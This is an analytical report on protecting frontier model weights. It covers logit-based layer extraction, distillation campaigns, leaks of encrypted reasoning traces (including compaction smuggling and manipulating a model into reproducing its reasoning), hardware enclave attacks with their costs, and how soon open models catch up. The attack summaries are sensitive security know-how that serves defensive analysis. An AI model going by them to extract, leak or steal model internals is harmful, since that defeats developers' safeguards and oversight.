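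A real model has thousands of internal numbers and tens of thousands of tokens. The attacker collects a list of token scores for each of many prompts and calculates how many independent lists are needed to build all of them. That number is the model's width, and the attacker can recover the last layer from the lists, up to the same kind of ambiguity.

Companies didn't publish the full scores, but some showed the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let users raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues worked out the remaining scores by raising those of a few tokens at a time. For less than $20 in queries, they recovered the final layers of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000.

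OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them. OpenAI stopped users from combining adjusted scores with reported probabilities in the way the attack required. When Brown and colleagues reviewed earlier work almost two years later, they still used this attack as their example of exact extraction from a large language model.

The method doesn't extend easily to earlier layers, because the operations between layers break the simple proportions it depends on. If the example model had a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and a width of 16,000, its last layer would have 3.2 billion weights, or 0.32% of the total, which wouldn't be enough for a thief to run the model.

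### Training an imitation

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the quality of an imitation depends partly on how many answers the imitator gets and how much computing power they have for training. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, explains that distillation saves so much work because the imitator can start from finished solutions. The original developer has to improve a model over repeated cycles, in which the model attempts hard problems and learns from the solutions that succeed.

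Limits on outbound data don't help against copying through outputs. A billion tokens of text is about 4 GB, so even a limit of 10 KB per second would let that much out in less than five days. Generating the tokens would cost about $5,000 at RAND's 2024 upper bound on running costs, $5 per million tokens.

Lawfare reports that in February 2026, Anthropic said Chinese labs had exchanged 16 million messages with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A busy customer could easily exceed the average of about 670 exchanges per account, so the developer has to detect that the accounts are connected. Just Security attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, which sought Claude's coding and tool-use abilities. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers so it could train its own model on the grades. Google reported one attack on Gemini that involved 100,000 queries.

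### The American warning and China's reply

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens over millions of requests from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among developers and used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions. When a provider blocked one route, their software switched to another.

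The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of this. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that this is a weaker charge than saying the government directed it. The article also reports that none of the six companies answered requests for comment, and that a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's AI development.

A day after the warning, China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry described distillation as common practice, said some American companies had distilled Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms.

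Moonshot had already answered a similar charge in July, when a White House official said the company had used Anthropic's Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model. A Moonshot employee joked that training a new frontier model in the 15 days between the two releases would be a world record (华尔街见闻, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). A Moonshot executive denied that K3 was a distilled copy and attributed its performance to an original architecture (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised K3 on other grounds, agreed that distillation couldn't account for its performance. Outside researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

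These replies make it unlikely that K3 is simply a copy of Fable. They don't rule out the agencies' narrower claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable's output in training. A model with an original architecture can still learn from another model's answers, and 15 days may be enough for a late stage of training.

Some of the agencies' details look unreliable. They say DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The general accusation is better supported, because Anthropic and OpenAI had separately reported similar activity, though both compete with the accused firms.

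The agencies advise American companies to look for suspicious patterns across accounts, share what they find, and subtly worsen the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it. Blocking the account would at least let the customer appeal.

### Hidden reasoning

Imitators especially want the reasoning a model produces before it answers, because that reasoning includes mistakes and corrections as well as the result. OpenAI normally shows users only a summary. It sends the full reasoning to the user's computer encrypted, and the computer returns it with the next message so the model can continue from it.

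Researchers found in August 2026 that this encryption didn't keep the reasoning secret. According to the abstract that Schneier (2026) quotes in *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces*, they could pass one model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, which would write it out. This worked with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They also decoded 315,320 blocks of reasoning that developers had published without knowing the contents, and found 182 credentials in them.

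The companies introduced defences, but the security firm Xint got around OpenAI's that same month. The flaw was in compaction, a feature that shortens long conversations. *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* (Becker, 2026) reports that extracting a piece of reasoning took three requests. The published demonstration used small puzzles, so it shows that the method worked but not that anyone used it on a large scale. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 23 October, and Xint disclosed it three days later. A separate compaction flaw, described in *GhostCompact* (Becker, 2026), had made using OpenAI's models almost free, which would have made distillation cheaper too.

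At least one group has extracted a model's reasoning in practice. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes activity that began in early July 2026. Without breaking any encryption or getting into a database, the operators manipulated the model into reproducing its reasoning, which OpenAI's servers had to decrypt for the model to use.

*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI had reduced the success rate of one such attack in its own tests from 54.0% on GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also found that models trained on exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security than those trained on summaries. O'Shei objects that customers need to see the reasoning to notice when an AI agent is going wrong. This is a real drawback of hiding it, particularly for agents that can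 delete files or spend money.

### What an imitation lacks

| | Stolen weights | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | All of the original's | Mostly those the imitator asked about, usually weaker |
| Further cost | Machines to run the model | A base model, a training run and machines |
| Safety training | The original's, until the thief removes it | Whatever the imitator adds or happens to copy |
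| Keeping up with new versions | Another theft | More questions to the new model |

Brown and colleagues write that imitations typically perform significantly worse than the original. The gap may matter most for rare and dangerous abilities, because the imitator has to think to ask about them and get past the filters to collect the answers. A stolen copy of the weights already has those abilities, and the thief can take as long as needed to find them.

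Stolen weights are easier to identify than an imitation trained on the model's outputs. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit mark in one layer of a model, which is long enough to record when and where that copy was in use. They could still read the mark after further training, but didn't test whether a thief could remove it deliberately. A mark like this can't identify an imitation, because the imitation's weights come from a different training run.

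## The cost of breaking the lock and how long a model stays worth stealing

A stolen model loses value as other developers catch up with it. A hardware lock can therefore be good enough even if someone eventually breaks it, provided the weights no longer matter by then.

### The time condition

Three lengths of time decide whether the lock holds for long enough:

- *a*, the time an attacker needs to gain access to the ciphertext and to a machine or chip that can open it;
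- *b*, the time they then need to break the lock and copy the weights;
- *v*, the time from the start of the attack until the weights stop mattering.

The lock is sufficient against that attacker if *a* + *b* > *v*.

Suppose a criminal group needs four months to get an accomplice hired at a data center (*a*), and the accomplice needs two weeks to extract the key (*b*). If the model will matter for only another three months, the group is too late. A host already has the machines and the ciphertext, so its *a* is close to zero and the lock's protection depends on *b* alone.

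Adding *a* and *b* can overstate the lock's strength, because an attacker can work on both at once. If the group also needs five months to invent its method, the sum is nine and a half months. But the group can develop the method on chips it has bought while the accomplice applies for jobs, so the attack takes five and a half months, which is soon enough if the model stays worth stealing for six.

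An attacker can start developing an attack before the target model exists. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) assumes that AI accelerators last about three years, or that owners upgrade every two, and argues that this turnover limits the impact of attacks. But models go out of date faster than chips. An attack on the H100 that takes a year to develop may come too late for the model running today, but it would be ready for every model that developers load onto those chips afterwards. Unless the hardware is new, it is safer to assume that *b* is only the time needed to repeat an attack somebody has already developed.

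An attacker who wants money also has to earn more than they spend. The lock is enough to deter them if *c* > *p* × *w*, where *c* is the cost of the attempt, *p* is its chance of success and *w* is the profit from using or selling the copy. Suppose, for illustration, that a copy earns $2 million a month until people can download an equally good model. If that model is three months away and the theft takes two, the attacker has one month to profit, so *w* is $2 million. With a 50% chance of success, the attempt makes sense only if it costs less than $1 million.

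This second condition won't deter a government that wants the model for its intelligence service or anyone who wants to do damage, so only the time condition matters against them.

### What the published attacks cost

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) recommends grading attackers by their abilities instead of treating "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property. The table therefore lists equipment, access and skill separately, though the skill ratings are judgements.

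| Attack | Equipment | Access needed | Skill | Demonstrated target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under $50 | DDR4 memory slot and host software | Electronics and low-level programming | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | DDR4 memory slot and host software | Electronics and low-level programming | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5 memory slot and host software | Simple soldering, expert programming | Intel SGX and TDX, application keys on AMD |
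| DDRop | $159 in parts | DDR5 memory slot for a few minutes, and host software | Board assembly and low-level programming | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Fabricked | None | Host software, including start-up firmware | Expert firmware programming | AMD SEV-SNP, since patched |
| GPUBreach | None | Permission to run code on the same GPU | Expert GPU programming | RTX A6000 with error correction off |
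| Kraken | Electromagnetic probe and recorder | Close to the chip, or a metre away for weaker results | Signal analysis | Small NVIDIA board, RTX 4090 |
| Voltage glitching | A cheap hobbyist circuit board | Possession of the card | Electronics | NVIDIA CMP 170HX mining card |
| Reading fuses with an ion beam | Several hundred thousand dollars, or about $200 an hour to rent | Possession of the chip, which the attack destroys | Chip-analysis laboratory | 40-nanometre microcontroller |

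None of the attacks in this table copied a frontier model out of a data-center accelerator. The memory-slot attacks matter because the H100 design sends the data key through the CPU.

The equipment for physical attacks has become much cheaper. Keysight's *Security Highlight* says that excluding these attacks from the threat model made sense when snooping on a memory bus took million-dollar equipment. Lasers that disturb a chip at a chosen moment have become cheaper too. Keysight (2025) describes one that a researcher built from scratch and puts the cost of such home-made systems at less than €1,000.

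The attacks can also be quick. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that WireTap produced a signing key in under 45 minutes. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) includes a description of TEE.fail as a "three-minute attack", although getting control of the host's software first can take much longer.

At these prices, almost anyone can afford the equipment. Most people still can't carry out the attack because they would need to open the server and control its software, but a host can do both.

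*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes physical attacks by well-equipped adversaries as "selective rather than industrial". That is somewhat reassuring for a regulator who wants to control thousands of chips, because defeating a few of them doesn't free an attacker from the rules. It is much less reassuring for a developer, because a thief may need to defeat only one server to get the key to the whole model.

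### Finding an attack and repeating it

The $159 for DDRop doesn't include the time of the nine researchers, at four institutions, who worked on the attack. Someone repeating it doesn't have to pay for that time, because De Meulemeester and colleagues released the circuit diagrams, board files and firmware. Lin and colleagues also published the code for GPUBreach.

The best figures for invasive chip analysis come from a contest to extract a secret from Raspberry Pi's RP2350 microcontroller. Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025), in *RP2350 Hacking Challenge*, estimate that a skilled attacker would need one to two weeks to work out their ion-beam method on practice chips, then one to two days to get a key from each target. Renting the machine costs $200 an hour, or two to three times that with a trained operator.

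Based on those figures, development would cost roughly $16,000 to $48,000 if the work required the machine and its operator for eight hours every working day. Each chip after that would cost roughly $3,200 to $9,600. The real costs should be lower, because some of the work happens away from the machine.

A finished attack can look easy even if it was hard to find. Another winner of the contest, quoted in Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, made the chip skip one of two specific instructions as it rebooted. The flaw seems straightforward in retrospect, but the winner called the work "a multi-month project" with many dead ends.

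An H100 would cost more to attack, but there is no good public figure for how much more. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) notes that AI accelerators have features too small for most common ion-beam editing tools to resolve. This is a strong obstacle to rewiring the chip, but it may be a weaker one to reading a fuse, since a fuse can be much larger than the smallest features around it. On the 40-nanometre microcontroller, each repeating fuse cell measured about 571 by 438 nanometres. The H100's fuses may be of a different type, so the microcontroller's price is best treated as a minimum.

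### Four chips or sixty-four

Suppose an invasive attack on an accelerator works 25% of the time, a figure chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and every failure destroys the chip.

Each attempt uses one chip and succeeds one time in four, so extracting one reusable key takes 1 / 0.25 = 4 chips on average. Reading sixteen shares of a model from sixteen separate chips takes 16 × 4 = 64 chips on average.

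*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) uses a price of $30,000 for an H100. At that price, the key costs $120,000 in chips and the sixteen shares cost $1.92 million, not counting laboratory work. In the invented example above, where the attempt was worth $1 million, a thief would pay for the key but not for the shares.

An attacker who budgets for the average number of chips may buy too few. A 95% chance of getting the key requires eleven chips, and a 95% chance of getting all sixteen shares requires about ninety.

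Several assumptions drive the result:

- **The success rate.** At one in two, the attacker needs 2 chips for the key or 32 for the shares. At one in ten, they need 10 or 160.
- **No learning.** If the attacker's success rate rises to three in four after the first success, the other fifteen shares take only 20 more chips, for a total of 24.
- **Failure destroys the chip.** Zonenberg and colleagues saw only a small chance of damage when attacking the microcontroller. On the other hand, a presentation at BSides Las Vegas (2025), a security conference, proposed fitting GPUs with a sensor that deliberately destroys them during an attempt to extract a key.
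- **A supply of identical shares.** Sixty-four chips hold four complete copies of the model. A host with only one copy would have to ask the developer to approve about 48 replacements, which should attract attention. A host with a hundred copies has 1,600 chips and could lose 48 less conspicuously.
- **Each share stays on its own chip.** If the attack leaves a chip working but readable, the host can restart the system sixteen times and load a different share onto that chip each time. The average then falls from 64 chips to four.

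The last assumption matters most, and a developer can influence it. Per-chip keys stop the host from moving shares around, but on an H100 server the developer would also have to stop the CPU's confidential virtual machine from assigning shares freely. Sixteen unexplained restarts would be another warning sign.

A thief can reuse an H100's identity key only while the broker accepts that chip, and must also pass the broker's checks on the CPU. Someone with access to the CPU's memory slots would probably choose a cheap interposer over an invasive attack that destroys four accelerators. The cost of an invasive attack is therefore the cost of breaking the lock only if the developer has closed the cheaper routes.

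### How long until a free model is as good

One way to estimate *v* is to measure how soon anyone can download a model with similar abilities. After that, most thieves have little reason to steal the older model.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on a common index. It matches each open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, with the earliest publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

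Other measures give somewhat longer periods:

| Measure | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka, selected major releases since 2024 | 64 to 175 days at release |
| Epoch AI, general ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

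The four-month average comes from *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's cybersecurity figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which places GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, where closed models stood 6 to 7 months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two other open models and reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and had since narrowed.

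These figures count from a model's release. If its lead lasts three months and the thief begins two months after release, *v* is one month. A model stolen before release could stay ahead of anything public for longer than the table suggests because, as Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

The gap also depends on how well developers protect their models. If American companies stopped the distillation campaigns described earlier, open models might fall further behind, and stolen weights would then stay valuable longer.

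Setting *v* at three or seven months makes surprisingly little difference to the clearest cases:

| Attacker | Time needed | Does the lock last long enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Host using DDRop on an approved Intel server | Minutes to install, once the device and software are ready | No |
| Thief with the ciphertext and their own Intel server, if the broker accepts any genuine chip | Probably days, using a known attack | No |
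| Outside thief, if the broker accepts only guarded, listed machines | Mostly the time needed to get inside | Possibly |
| Laboratory reading an H100's identity key | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anyone calculating all the weights from electromagnetic signals | About 600,000 years of computer time per accelerator | Yes, with current methods |

A few extra months of useful life could determine whether a model is worth stealing for an outside thief. For the host, *a* + *b* is so short that even a model with a lead of a few weeks would be worth attacking.

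### Commercial value and danger

A model's commercial value depends on what customers could use instead. They switch when a better or cheaper model appears, even one from the same developer, so a thief who wants to compete for them has little time to profit.

The danger from a stolen model depends on what it lets an attacker do that they couldn't do otherwise. A better model has little effect on that danger if it stays on its developer's servers, behind filters and account checks. An older model that no longer earns money can therefore still be the most capable one a thief could run without supervision.

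Cybersecurity shows how this danger fades. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits, or working attacks on software, from start to finish. Less than five months later, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that it also had strong abilities of this kind, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they report that a US government assessment also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models for cyber ability.

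A criminal who can download GLM-5.3 has less reason to steal Mythos Preview. Stealing it would do less harm now than in April, but only because the dangerous capabilities are now available to everyone.

A lock can be useful even if it only delays a theft. Fasano and colleagues say that selected defenders used their early access to Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If a lock delays a theft by four months, defenders have four more months to fix such flaws. The inequality doesn't include this benefit, because under it a lock that fails one day too early is a complete failure.

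Other dangers may last longer. If developers of open models keep dangerous biology out of their training data, a stolen model with that knowledge could remain rare for years. Stolen weights can also become more useful over time, as people write better software for running them as agents. A developer should therefore estimate *v* separately for each serious danger and protect the weights for the longest of these periods.

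Running a model of the same ability also gets easier. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer GPU matched frontier performance within a year or less. The trillion-parameter example needs about sixteen H100s, so at first a leak would mostly help organisations. After a year, many individuals might be able to run a similarly capable model at home, whether or not anyone had stolen the original.

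### One readable copy is enough

The lock has to hold against every attacker for as long as the model is worth stealing, because any attacker who breaks it can publish the weights. Everyone else can then get the model in the time it takes to download a terabyte, without an approved chip or a laboratory, and the developer can't revoke their access.

A lock that would probably stop any one group can still fail when many groups try to break it. If ten groups each have an independent 10% chance of getting a plaintext copy while the model is still worth stealing, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

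Stealing a cluster that still runs the model is less serious than extracting the weights, because the developer may be able to cut the cluster off. Once thieves extract the weights, the developer can't make that model secret again, though it can still protect its next one.

### Does AI favour the attacker?

AI could shorten *b* by making new attacks cheaper to find. The best evidence is Anthropic's July 2026 result on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years before Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The person supervising it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

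For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break. Anthropic says developers would have to double the size of HAWK's keys to restore the intended security.

Sixty hours is far less than any estimate of *v* above. If attackers could reliably find new flaws that quickly, the difficulty of finding them would protect a model only briefly.

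But the $100,000 is the cost of one successful search, and it doesn't show how many other searches would fail. Anthropic spent a similar amount on the AES result described earlier, which leaves the full cipher unbroken. Anthropic's gains against some other well-known methods were small. So far, a thief who paid $100,000 for an attack on the encrypted weights would have nothing usable.

Checking the AI's work can also take longer than producing it. Mythos Preview found the AES improvement in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. This would slow down a thief less than a scientist, because a thief can test the attack by trying the recovered key on the stolen file and seeing whether the weights decrypt.

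Software is a more immediate concern. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six recent releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The same approach could work against an open-source inference server such as vLLM, where an attacker could read a fix before every operator has installed it and wouldn't need to find the original flaw.

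Defenders can use the same models, and developers and chip makers can run them on source code and designs that outsiders don't have. This worked well for HAWK, because researchers found the weakness before anyone had deployed the scheme. The weakness would have been much harder to deal with if a manufacturer had already burned HAWK keys into its accelerators.

Finding a flaw helps defenders most if someone can fix it. Operators can patch an inference server within hours, and a chip designer can correct a circuit before production. But Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't repair the memory encryption in processors it has already sold. For flaws like that, AI gives attackers an advantage until owners replace the hardware.

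*Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion, which makes a general recall very unlikely. A developer, however, only needs to replace or stop using the machines that hold its weights. At $30,000 per chip, new accelerators would cost $480,000 for one copy of the example model and $48 million for a hundred copies. The developer could move the old chips to work that doesn't involve secret weights. If the flaw is in the CPU, it may not need new accelerators at all, as long as a CPU with a better design exists.
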